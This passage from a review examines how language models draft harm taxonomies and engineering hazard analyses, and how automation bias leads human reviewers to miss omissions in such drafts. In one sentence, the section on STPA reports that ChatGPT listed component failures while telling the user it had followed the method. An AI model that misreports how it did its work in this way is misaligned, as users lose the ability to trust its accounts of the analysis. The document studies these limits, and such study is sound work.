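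The kinds of harm people considered also changed. At first, most started from ways the software could fail. After using Farsight, more of them considered people who would never use the product, and harms that follow from other harms. One participant saw a suggestion that software for screening job applicants might reject people unfairly, and added that the employer could lose money in the long run by excluding qualified candidates. A model can therefore help people think of indirect and gradual harms even if none of its text appears in the final list. Participants wrote the second list right after using the tool, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts. It also didn't test whether the tool's examples drew attention away from other harms, a possibility that Wang and colleagues raise.

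### From thinking up harms to reviewing them

Several professionals who tried AHA! worried that such a tool replaces thinking up harms with reviewing them. The tool produced about 820 answers for each situation. At one minute per answer, a reviewer would need almost 14 hours to read them all. One interviewee thought a list of hundreds of problems might persuade executives to pay for more safety work, but another pointed out that someone would have to work out which harms a team could act on.

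Salience bias could return when people review a model's list of harms. A tired reviewer might remove slow and diffuse harms because the dramatic ones seem more urgent. One interviewee wanted the tool to show how severe each harm was, to help teams choose. Buçinca and colleagues advise caution about automating such choices because they depend on values.

Participants in the Farsight study disagreed about a diffuse harm. The tool suggested that students who didn't use a mathematics tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants considered harms of this kind crucial, while others objected to counting harms to people who don't use the product. If the second group had compiled the taxonomy, it would have left out this harm even though the model had suggested it. An omission from a finished taxonomy can therefore come from the people who edited the draft, and only the original draft would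 reveal this.

People with more experience of the subject also disagreed. Seven researchers, four of whom co-wrote the paper, scored the 989 harms that participants had collected, and each harm received three scores. Agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 1 would be perfect. One harm, damage to journalists' reputations from a wrong summary, received severity scores of 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. Wang and colleagues found no significant change in the average likelihood or severity of harms after people used the tool, but scores this inconsistent could easily hide a change.

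Time pressure may make people review a model's suggestions less carefully. In a study by Govers and colleagues, teams mostly used the model when they had run out of ideas or were nearly out of time, and one participant said that under pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". When they had enough time, participants preferred to develop their own ideas first, which resembles independent listing and should reduce the risk of anchoring on the model's draft. An earlier version of the tool posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and patronising.

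### Considerations missing from a tool based on incidents

Tools that retrieve past incidents give people real cases to work with, but those cases may not be relevant. Farsight displays headlines from the AI Incident Database, and participants rated this feature lower than the others, partly because many of the articles had little to do with their product.

Tang and colleagues ran a user study of RiskLens, their tool for searching 2,034 incidents. Each of the 21 participants, most of whom were familiar with AI from university study or research, chose a product and drew a diagram of their plan for assessing its risks. They then explored the tool's incidents and scenarios and revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and rigour. However, the study had no control group and nobody else rated the plans, so the extra time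 spent thinking might explain the higher ratings.

The gaps that participants noticed are more informative. Besides the eight features that the original tool compared, participants wanted to know whether a failure had affected vulnerable groups, which laws applied, what safeguards existed, how a company handled personal data and how damage had spread. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response:

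| Subject | Added features |
|---|---|
| Harm and its causes | Category of harm, how the failure happened |
| People affected | Vulnerable groups |
| Law | Country, regulations |
| Response | Existing safeguards, feasibility of mitigation, cost of mitigation |
| Data | Types, sources, visibility |
| Spread | Speed, whether the harm spreads widely or stays contained |

Some features had little influence on the ranking of incidents. The ranking model learns a weight for each feature by imitating relevance scores from GPT-4o. Vulnerable groups ranked 15th of the 21 features, with a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.84 for the deployment setting (a web app, for example). A user who cares about vulnerable groups may therefore still see incidents that involve similar technology but affect different people. The feature for whether a harm spreads widely or stays contained, the closest to a measure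 of diffuse harm, came last. Its weight of 0.006 is too small to distinguish from zero, so two incidents that differ only in this respect would get almost the same score.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the tool's recommendations with those of a simple text search. It preferred the original tool's recommendations in 86.2% of comparisons and the expanded tool's in 91.4%. But GPT-4o used new criteria based on participants' comments in the second test, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither figure measures whether the incidents cover more kinds of harm. Tang and colleagues point out that a collection of incidents can grow while its descriptions still leave out an important distinction.

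Real cases can also change how people rate harms. One participant first listed "bias, misinformation, and job displacement" from intuition, then decided after seeing the incidents to adjust the scores to fit them. This is sensible for misinformation, which incident databases record often, but the databases contain very few job losses. Someone who lowered the score for job displacement for that reason would be treating a gap in the database as evidence of safety. The paper doesn't report which way the participant's scores moved.

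### Vivid stories that broaden a list

Nahar and colleagues used vividness to fill gaps in lists of harms, although it may also cause such gaps. Their severe and surprising stories, such as the one about the neglected accessibility lift, were for developers with little interest in responsible AI. The idea came from meetings and interviews at a technology company in 2023. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none.

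The researchers suspect that news coverage was partly to blame. Developers who hear mainly about AI that discriminates by gender or race may assume that a project involving neither has no ethical risks, and so overlook privacy or safety. This would be a form of salience bias in people. But the explanation is a conjecture from one company, and the developers may simply have been busy or reluctant to do extra paperwork.

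Language models had a similar problem when the researchers used ordinary prompts. The stories were often generic and repeated familiar themes, such as race and gender. To avoid this, the researchers built a longer procedure, which they ran with GPT-4o:

1. The model lists both obvious and surprising stakeholders, then writes a story for each combination of stakeholder and type of harm.
2. It writes new stories, using the first ones as examples of what to avoid.
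3. A program sorts the stories into ten groups by similarity and takes a sample from the five smallest groups, where unusual stories are most likely to be.
4. The model adds concrete detail, makes the stories more severe and selects the two most severe ones.

By the researchers' measures, 99% of the resulting stories were severe and 78% were surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of stories from a simple prompt. In the study of 29 practitioners, those who read the new stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read the simpler ones, and named five times as many new categories of harm. The extra time probably explains some of the extra categories, but getting people to spend more time was part of the aim.

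This result is compatible with the suspicion about news coverage, because the stories were unfamiliar as well as vivid. A famous case may narrow people's attention, while a striking case that is new to them and about their own product may make them look for others. The study changed severity, surprise and concreteness together, so it cannot show which helped. A surprising story about a minor harm might have worked just as well.

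The full procedure would be a poor way to draft a taxonomy because its last step keeps only the most severe stories. Dramatic stories can also change what goes into a register. Someone who has read about the lift might write "employee trapped in lift" and leave out the months of postponed repairs. A drafter could instead use the steps that search for unusual stories, skip the selection by severity, and record the slow harm behind each story as a separate entry.

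## Comparisons with expert hazard analyses in engineering

Before a plant or vehicle goes into use, engineers often write a detailed worksheet of its hazards. Researchers can give a language model the same design and count the worksheet hazards that its draft misses. This should test coverage more reliably than the workshops and user studies, which had no such reference list. However, only some of the comparisons used a finished worksheet, while in others experts judged the model's analysis. The models' analyses were often incomplete, generic or wrong, but these studies provide little evidence that the missing hazards were the less salient ones.

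### Four ways to look for hazards

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) began in the chemical industry (Elhosary and Moselhi, 2024). A team works through a plant's diagram and combines guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", with properties such as flow and pressure. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the ways each part can fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team searches for unsafe control actions, which are commands that cause danger even if no part has broken. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variations in work can combine into an accident.

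For a pump that fills a chemical tank, the four methods might produce these entries:

| Method | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| HAZOP | More flow: the tank overflows |
| FMEA | The pump's seal wears out and leaks |
| STPA | The controller keeps the pump running after the tank is full |
| FRAM | A delivery arrives early, during a shift change, and nobody checks the level |

Procedures like these should reduce salience bias, because a HAZOP team has to consider "less flow" however dull it is. A model that does well with a structured method could still neglect dull hazards when it lists hazards without one.

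### A worksheet for a chemical process

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and prompt, then compared the models' worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. A later paper, Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* (2026), credits this study to Qi, who led a different one on STPA.

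Both results can be true because a scenario can closely resemble an expert's and still be wrong. For example, it might include the right valve and pressure problem but reverse cause and effect.

The low figure measures errors in what the models wrote, not coverage. A worksheet could contain every scenario on the experts' list along with many invalid ones. Neither figure identifies the missing hazards, so the study shows that the worksheets were unreliable but does not show salience bias. The one clear slant was that the models proposed mostly procedural safeguards, such as an instruction to check a valve. This is probably because procedures are easier to suggest without detailed knowledge of the plant, not because they are more vivid.

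Invalid entries also take up time that reviewers could spend looking for gaps. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a process that produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If the share of valid rows were the same as in Lee and colleagues' study, between 126 and 162 of the 200 would be invalid. Liang and Sin relied on experts' opinions of the output because few industrial worksheets are available for comparison.

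### Consumer products with known defects

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams chose six products from a US recall database: fire extinguishers, dehumidifiers, hammers, window blinds, dry erase boards and bath toys. In November 2023 they had ChatGPT 3.5 list the ways each product could fail or injure someone, then turn the list into an FMEA table. Thirteen product safety professionals completed 24 reviews of the results, none of which covered the bath toys.

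| What the experts rated | Average (1–5) | Rated good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the list of failures | 3.38 | 79% |
| Accuracy of the list | 3.25 | 71% |
| Severity scores | 2.58 | 46% |
| Likelihood scores | 2.35 | 30% |
| Scores for how hard a failure is to detect | 2.30 | 35% |

The rating for completeness is encouraging, and some experts were surprised by how many failures ChatGPT had listed. But the experts rated ChatGPT's list without first writing their own, so they may have overlooked the same failures. The products were also easy cases, because their hazards had already led to large recalls. Window-blind cords, for instance, have strangled hundreds of children since the 1970s. The rating is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT would cover rarely reported hazards well.

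The clearest omission was the pressure vessel of the fire extinguisher, a part so critical that outside inspectors regularly check it. Salience bias would predict the opposite, because a bursting metal cylinder is a vivid hazard. However, the cause can develop slowly. Collier and colleagues cite a carbon dioxide extinguisher that suddenly released its pressure after corrosion cracked it.

One comment about the ratings fits the hypothesis better. ChatGPT gave poor drainage a severity of only 5, but a reviewer objected that it could flood a house and thought ChatGPT had considered damage to the product but not to its surroundings. In FMEA, a team decides which failures to address first by multiplying scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, each usually from 1 to 10. If the other two scores were both 4, raising the severity from 5 to 8 would raise the total score from 80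 to 128. An underrated leak could therefore fall well down the list. However, other reviewers thought ChatGPT's numbers were too high, so the comment does not establish a pattern.

### Parts, systems and context

Several studies suggest that models are better at listing the failures of individual parts than the dangers of a whole system. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from MIT, compares the satellite hazards that ChatGPT listed with those that human analysts had identified earlier. In STPA, a hazard is a dangerous state of the whole system, in this case the satellite. ChatGPT instead listed failures of the satellite's components, but told the user it had followed the method.

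Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. Hazards that arise from interactions between several activities would be especially easy to miss without such reasoning. The finding concerns how the models worked and does not establish which hazards they missed, so it is evidence of incompleteness but not of salience bias.

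*From Checklists to Chatbots* (Hildebrandt and Arigi, 2025) reached a similar result for nuclear power with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1. The model wrote two scenarios in which a tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, then analysed how the operators might fail, using a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis and found that the model had skipped the narrative of events, the timeline and the breakdown of the operators' tasks, the steps that place an error in its context.

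The model listed six possible operator failures. The experts thought it had divided them too finely, though they didn't consider them incorrect. According to their comments, four of the six belong together, which leaves three. Counting entries would make the analysis look twice as thorough as it was. Hildebrandt and Arigi had no expert analysis of the same scenarios to compare with the model's, and the model had no documents from a real plant. The study therefore cannot show how many failures the model missed, or whether those were rare or undramatic.

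Language models seem to produce better hazard analyses when people work with them. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate on its own, but that a carefully designed combination of ChatGPT and people could outperform human experts. The experts can still have a lot of work to do. Siddique cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed needed correction.

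### Retrieval and specialist knowledge

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, has tested whether specialist documents and a fixed procedure can improve a model's list of hazards. Its tool, described in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, first turns a short account of a system into a description and a set of requirements, which an engineer corrects. The model then proposes hazards, guided by safety documents that the tool retrieves and by hazard categories from safety standards.

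Fraunhofer IKS tried the procedure on a small manufacturing case in which people work alongside machines. Its *Safety engineering support through generative AI and large language models* describes such a setting, where a robot arm and a worker assemble products together while a mobile robot delivers parts. The hazards the tool identified were better and more clearly structured than those from an ordinary language model, and identifying them took less expert effort than a traditional workshop. But the list was less complete than one by experts alone. This result does not establish salience bias, because it does not show whether the missing hazards were sudden, such as a blow from the arm, or gradual, such as strain from repetitive work.

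The tool's search method may explain part of the gap. The model writes a hypothetical document, and the tool looks for real ones that resemble it. If the model leaves out a hazard, the search is less likely to find a text that mentions it. Searching separately for each hazard category might reduce this problem.

In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026), a language model wrote reports on engine faults. The reports covered 34% of the relevant chains of cause and effect without information from a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and 71% with it. Diagnosing a fault differs from listing hazards in advance, but the result suggests that a model can leave out technical knowledge even when it is available.

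### Gaps in the experts' own lists

The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes work by Xu in which ChatGPT listed possible failures of products such as electric scooters and car seats, including some that human analysts had overlooked. A simple comparison with the analysts' worksheet would count these additional failures as errors or not count them at all.

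*Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), a study of motorised gates, autonomous transport vehicles, weaving machines and printing presses, also found that ChatGPT added useful scenarios. After expert feedback, ChatGPT's risk assessments fully matched the reference for all four. However, if an expert corrects a draft until it matches, the final match doesn't reveal what the model would have missed alone. The title compares this problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

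Experts can also overlook common, undramatic failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* examines how hospital teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams listed no failures related to omitted doses, although staff reported these to the hospital trust's incident database more often than any other failure. Using the database would have filled this gap. The teams also scored the severity and probability of failures much higher than the database suggested.

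A model that copied such a worksheet perfectly would have 100% coverage and still leave out the most frequently reported problem. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier research found some of these methods unreliable in healthcare. The methods may also be outdated. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that HAZOP and fault trees, which trace an accident back to its causes, rest on assumptions about accidents that are no longer complete for software-heavy systems.

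### Results from newer models

The largest recent comparison is by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases from car makers' safety analyses, all involving the same malfunction, in which a car produces unintended driving force. The cases differ in road, weather, traffic and speed. Nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first described what could happen and who was at risk. They then rated how common the situation is, how badly people could be hurt and how well a driver could prevent the harm. A table in the industry's safety standard converts these ratings into a risk class.

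The models were very good at naming the people at risk, scoring above 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. They were bad at describing how the accident would happen, where the best score was 0.20, from GPT-5.5. They often left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic. In one case, the experts described a car accelerating downhill towards another vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. Wu and colleagues' outline of that case mentions the distance but not the slope, so the model may not have known about the hill.

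The models also assigned risk classes poorly. The best F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.261. A few simple rules about speed, road type and similar facts scored 0.171, which was better than 5 of the 18 combinations. When asked to write out their reasoning first, the models rated 41% of the cases that needed safety measures as needing none, up from 15%. A register that kept only the higher classes would omit those cases.

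These results provide little information about salience bias. The researchers supplied the malfunction, so the models could not leave it out, and nearly all the cases concern possible collisions, so there were no slow harms to neglect. They do show that problems with context and ratings persisted in models released well after GPT-4o.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models find more hazards. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that carries out STPA and then used it to analyse its own hazards, such as sending out a report with unresolved errors. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26 of 29 safety principles, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. The researchers had written the principles themselves and detected them by searching for particular wording, so this is a narrower test than a comparison with an independent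 worksheet.

Nobody appears to have repeated any of the older comparisons on the same system with a 2026 model. Coverage has probably improved, since models have become more capable in general, but these studies do not measure the improvement.

### Which hazards were missing?

| Study | What the models left out | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Collier and colleagues | A fire extinguisher's pressure vessel | Sudden and vivid, sometimes with a slow cause |
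| *Using ChatGPT for STPA* | Dangerous states of a whole satellite | Dependent on the system |
| Hildebrandt and Arigi | Narrative, timeline and task breakdown | Steps of the method that supply context |
| Wu and colleagues | Road conditions, visibility and traffic | Dependent on the situation |
| Lee and colleagues, Fraunhofer IKS | Not identified | Unknown |

The most common known gap is missing context. It could hide diffuse harms, such as slower repairs for some tenants, but it can just as easily hide dramatic hazards, such as a gas leak that a tenant reports in unfamiliar words. Missing context is therefore a separate explanation from salience bias for incomplete drafts.

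Researchers could test for salience bias by labelling each hazard in an expert worksheet as sudden or gradual, then counting how many of each kind appear in a model's draft. Suppose a worksheet has 50 sudden hazards and 30 gradual ones, and the model finds 40 of the sudden hazards and 15 of the gradual ones. Its overall coverage would be 69%, but it would have found 80% of the sudden hazards and only 50% of the gradual ones, which would reveal a slant. The researchers would also need to compare hazards of similar severity and frequency, in case the gradual ones were less important.

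### From machinery to social harms

An engineering worksheet has a more limited scope than a harm taxonomy. A pipe has only a few properties, and a team can apply every guide word to each of them, but a chatbot's possible effects on its users and their community are much more open-ended. Engineers may disagree about how to organise an analysis, and Siddique expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees for the same system. But they would all agree that an explosion is a harm, whereas the participants in the Farsight study disagreed about whether to count some harms at all.

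"Slow" also has a different meaning in engineering. Corrosion may take years, but analysts typically list it on a worksheet because it can end in a leak or a burst. Many chronic social harms have no such final event. A model could therefore be good at listing slow causes of sudden accidents, which engineering textbooks discuss at length, and still overlook a gradual loss of skills.

Severity depends on the setting in both fields. In Siddique's example, an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is a minor problem in a supervised factory, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic and a critical one in the home of a person with dementia. An expert worksheet for the factory would be a poor reference list for the home, just as a harm taxonomy written for one group of users would be a poor reference for another.

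Some researchers want to use engineering methods for the harms of AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that STPA can reveal risks involving organisations and people, as well as technical faults. It cites a Google trial in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Fixing these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) proposes a lighter version that uses language models to help anticipate a broad range of harms from AI products.

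A fixed procedure can make part of the analysis more complete. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe control, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model writes the earlier lists of losses, hazards and controllers freely. If the model left "staff lose the ability to write difficult letters" off the housing association's list of losses, it could still fill every later slot without anyone noticing the omission. For social harms, the list of losses is much of the harm taxonomy, so salience bias could enter before the structured steps begin.

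## Why reviewers of a draft may not notice what is missing

Expert reviewers may not fill the gaps in a harm taxonomy drafted with a language model. They can check each entry against what they know, but a harm that the model left out has no entry to prompt them. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that people, including specialists, greatly underestimate how much an incomplete list omits. It is less certain how far a model's draft makes this worse, or whether reviewers overlook undramatic harms most often.

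### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete. The full tree covered reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Some participants saw a tree without three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Participants then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

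People who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved those failures to "all other problems". The researchers worked out what that category should have contained from the estimates of people who saw the full tree, 93 students and 13 professional mechanics. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the results in *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Who saw the shorter tree | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shorter tree | What "other" should have been |
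|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students should have raised "other" by 39 percentage points but raised it by only 6. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems too harsh, because the mechanics allowed for about 41% of what was missing, while the students who saw the same tree allowed for only 16%. Still, the groups of mechanics were small, and the mechanics overlooked more than half of the missing material.

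A second study repeated the result, and people who saw a shorter tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A taxonomy with gaps might therefore make a whole system look safer than it is. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when it was split into two. A draft that divides fraud into nine entries and gives unequal service one could thus make fraud seem more important by comparison, even to reviewers who read every entry carefully.

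Reviewing a draft differs somewhat from the task in these experiments. The participants divided up failures and did not try to name missing causes, so a reviewer who looks for gaps might do better. The experiments also did not compare vivid branches with dull ones, so they do not test salience bias. However, Slovic and colleagues separately list ways that experts go wrong, including slowness to detect chronic, cumulative effects. They give the example of coal power, where people had long recognised accidents to miners as one of the harms but took much longer to discover what acid rain does to ecosystems.

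### Why people underestimated the missing branches

In Slovic and colleagues' explanation, people overlook causes missing from the tree because those causes are harder to recall, which is the availability heuristic again. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a rival explanation called partition dependence, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. In its five studies, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, though leading experts in decision analysis also showed it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, supported partition dependence but found that it varied more with context than expected.

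An equal split cannot fully explain the results for the car. The shorter tree had four categories, so people who began with an equal split would start each at 25%. Anyone who then raised "other" partway to the correct 47% would give it more than 25%, but the first group of students gave it 14%, and the other two groups also stayed below 25%. These participants apparently thought "other" should get less than an equal share, which suggests that few of the missing causes came to mind.

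Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separately tested three explanations for the underestimation. They found that difficulty in recalling causes was a broad problem, and that ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to added to it. The tree's credibility explained none of the underestimation, although people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like. If the same is true of harm taxonomies, warning reviewers that a model's draft is unreliable might make them check its entries more carefully without helping them think of missing ones.

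### Siddique's model of a narrowed review

Siddique has built a mathematical model of what happens when engineers review a safety analysis that a language model has drafted. It describes four ways in which the draft could reduce their ability to find missing hazards, and gives each a number for the share of that ability that remains:

| Mechanism | How it works | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
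| Framing | The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Time spent checking | Reviewers spend about 70% of their effort verifying entries, which is easier to finish than an open-ended search | 0.3 |
| Doubt | Reviewers who think of a hazard that the model lacks doubt themselves and sometimes drop it | 0.7 |
| Shortened schedules | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and allow less time for the analysis | 0.6 |

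In the housing association's case, a draft organised around security might lead the reviewer to think of another kind of fraud before slow repairs. The reviewer would then spend most of the afternoon checking the fraud entries. If the reviewer did think of slow repairs, their absence from the draft might make them seem too trivial to add.

Siddique multiplies the numbers because each mechanism reduces whatever ability the others leave. Framing, checking and doubt together leave reviewers with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of their normal ability to find missing hazards. Shortened schedules reduce this to about 0.10, or about a tenth of the normal rate.

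The example assumes that a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the model finds 65%. Siddique compares four orders of work:

1. **The model drafts and one person reviews.** The draft contains 65% of the hazards, and the reviewer finds a few of the other 35%. The total is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.
2. **Three people and the model work independently.** A lead analyst then merges their lists. After a deduction of 0.12 for blind spots that people and the model share, the total is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.
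3. **People do the analysis and the model helps with the paperwork.** The model formats tables and checks references to standards. A small loss occurs when some of the safety reasoning slips into the model's tasks, which gives 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84.
4. **One person works first and the model then looks for gaps.** The person's list narrows the model's search somewhat, and the person accepts 70% of its valid suggestions. The total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

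Reviewing the draft therefore leaves the organisation 17 points worse off than if the person had worked alone. Adding reviewers helps, but slowly. By Siddique's formula, three reviewers of the same draft would bring the total to 0.73, and it would take ten to pass 0.85. A better model would also help, but it would have to find about 84% of the hazards before a single reviewer with its draft did as well as a person alone. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, which does not match the paper's formula.

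### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Siddique calls the numbers illustrative and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique argues that the paper's general conclusions hold for a wide range of values, but the warning about drafts doesn't hold for all values. If reviewers kept more than about two-thirds of their ability to find missing hazards, instead of a tenth, reviewing the draft would beat working alone. If they kept all of it, the total would be 0.95.

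The value of 0.3 for checking has the largest effect and is probably too low. Using it means assuming that someone who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much. People usually find the more obvious hazards early, so the first hour of a search should turn up more than the third hour.

The ranking of independent work and the people-first order is even less secure, because Siddique's formulas treat shared blind spots differently. The formula for independent work in effect assumes that people and the model either both find or both miss 30% of the hazards, and that they miss 40% of that 30%, which gives the 0.12. The people-first formula deducts nothing for shared blind spots, although a model looking for gaps in a person's list could easily miss the same hazards as that person.

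Schedules also get uneven treatment. Siddique says that time pressure affects the people-first order too, but the formula leaves it out. The next table recalculates the totals with the same assumption for each order of work:

| Assumption | Reviewing a draft | Independent work by three people and the model | One person first, then the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique's figures | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
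| No shared blind spots | 0.68 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| Shared blind spots in every order | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Only 60% of the normal time in every order | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Independent work does best in every row except Siddique's own, partly because it uses three people. With only one, it would still beat the people-first order, reaching 0.95 without shared blind spots and 0.84 with them. But this small lead depends on other guesses, including that the lead analyst keeps every valid finding while a person working first rejects 30% of the model's.

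The most surprising result, in the last row, is that starting with people loses its advantage when they have too little time. If an organisation cuts everyone's time by 40%, starting with people is no better than having them review a draft, because the person finds only 51% of the hazards before the model begins.

### Evidence on automation bias

Siddique bases the four mechanisms on research into automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. Reviewers make an error of omission when a harm missing from the draft is still missing from the final taxonomy.

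Experiments often measure only errors of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, found that the rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% in a sample of the general public and 3.9% in a sample of people at the US Military Academy at West Point. The study's design could not detect errors of omission, because respondents had no chance to correct anything before they saw the advice.

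Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures but told participants that an AI had produced them. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as mixed-up digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. An omission may be even harder to catch, because the reviewer has no wrong figure to look at.

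Some participants had to correct each figure they rejected, and they rejected fewer than the others did. This fits the idea that people avoid extra work, and adding a harm to a taxonomy takes more work than correcting a number. However, these participants also rejected fewer figures that were right, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which counts against a strong effect of first impressions.

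People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, so the choice of reviewers could matter as much as the instructions they receive. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people who worked from scratch, whose errors were more random. Agreement between reviewers can then give a false impression of quality, because the same suggestions have influenced all of them. Siddique's estimate for ten reviewers is probably too optimistic, since the formula assumes that each reviewer has an independent chance of finding a missing hazard.

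Other research supports parts of the model. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestions when they had less time. Similarly, participants in the workshops described earlier became less critical under time pressure. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

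Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little knowledge of the task or stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. All four without it gave domain experts tasks that fitted their work, as did three of the nine, where the evidence of bias was much weaker. Experts who review a taxonomy for a system they know may therefore rely less on a draft than Beck and colleagues' participants did. But the survey concerns whether people accept bad recommendations rather than whether they notice omissions, and the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment were also experts working on a familiar subject.

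### A test with planted faults

The closest test of reviewing a draft for omissions comes from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers write 72 reviews. The developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch and another third starting from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit and extend. For the rest, they received a review that mentioned every planted fault. The researchers had written it but presented it as automatic.

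| | No draft | GPT-4's draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the draft (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines of code with comments, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Reviewers' confidence (1–5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's draft review found no more of the planted faults than developers who started from nothing, even though the draft had already identified 42% of them. They kept 89% of GPT-4's comments and concentrated on the parts of the program it had mentioned, while developers without a draft looked in more varied places. The two groups did not differ significantly in the time they took or in their confidence in their reviews.

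These results allow a rough check on Siddique's numbers. GPT-4 missed 58% of the planted faults. Developers who had its draft raised the total found from 42% to 50%, so they caught about 14% of what it had missed. Developers without a draft found half of all the faults. By this measure, reviewers with the draft were about 28% as likely to find a missing fault as they would have been without it. That is nearly three times what Siddique assumes but far below the two-thirds needed in the example. At 28%, reviewing the draft in Siddique's example would give 0.73, still well below 0.85.

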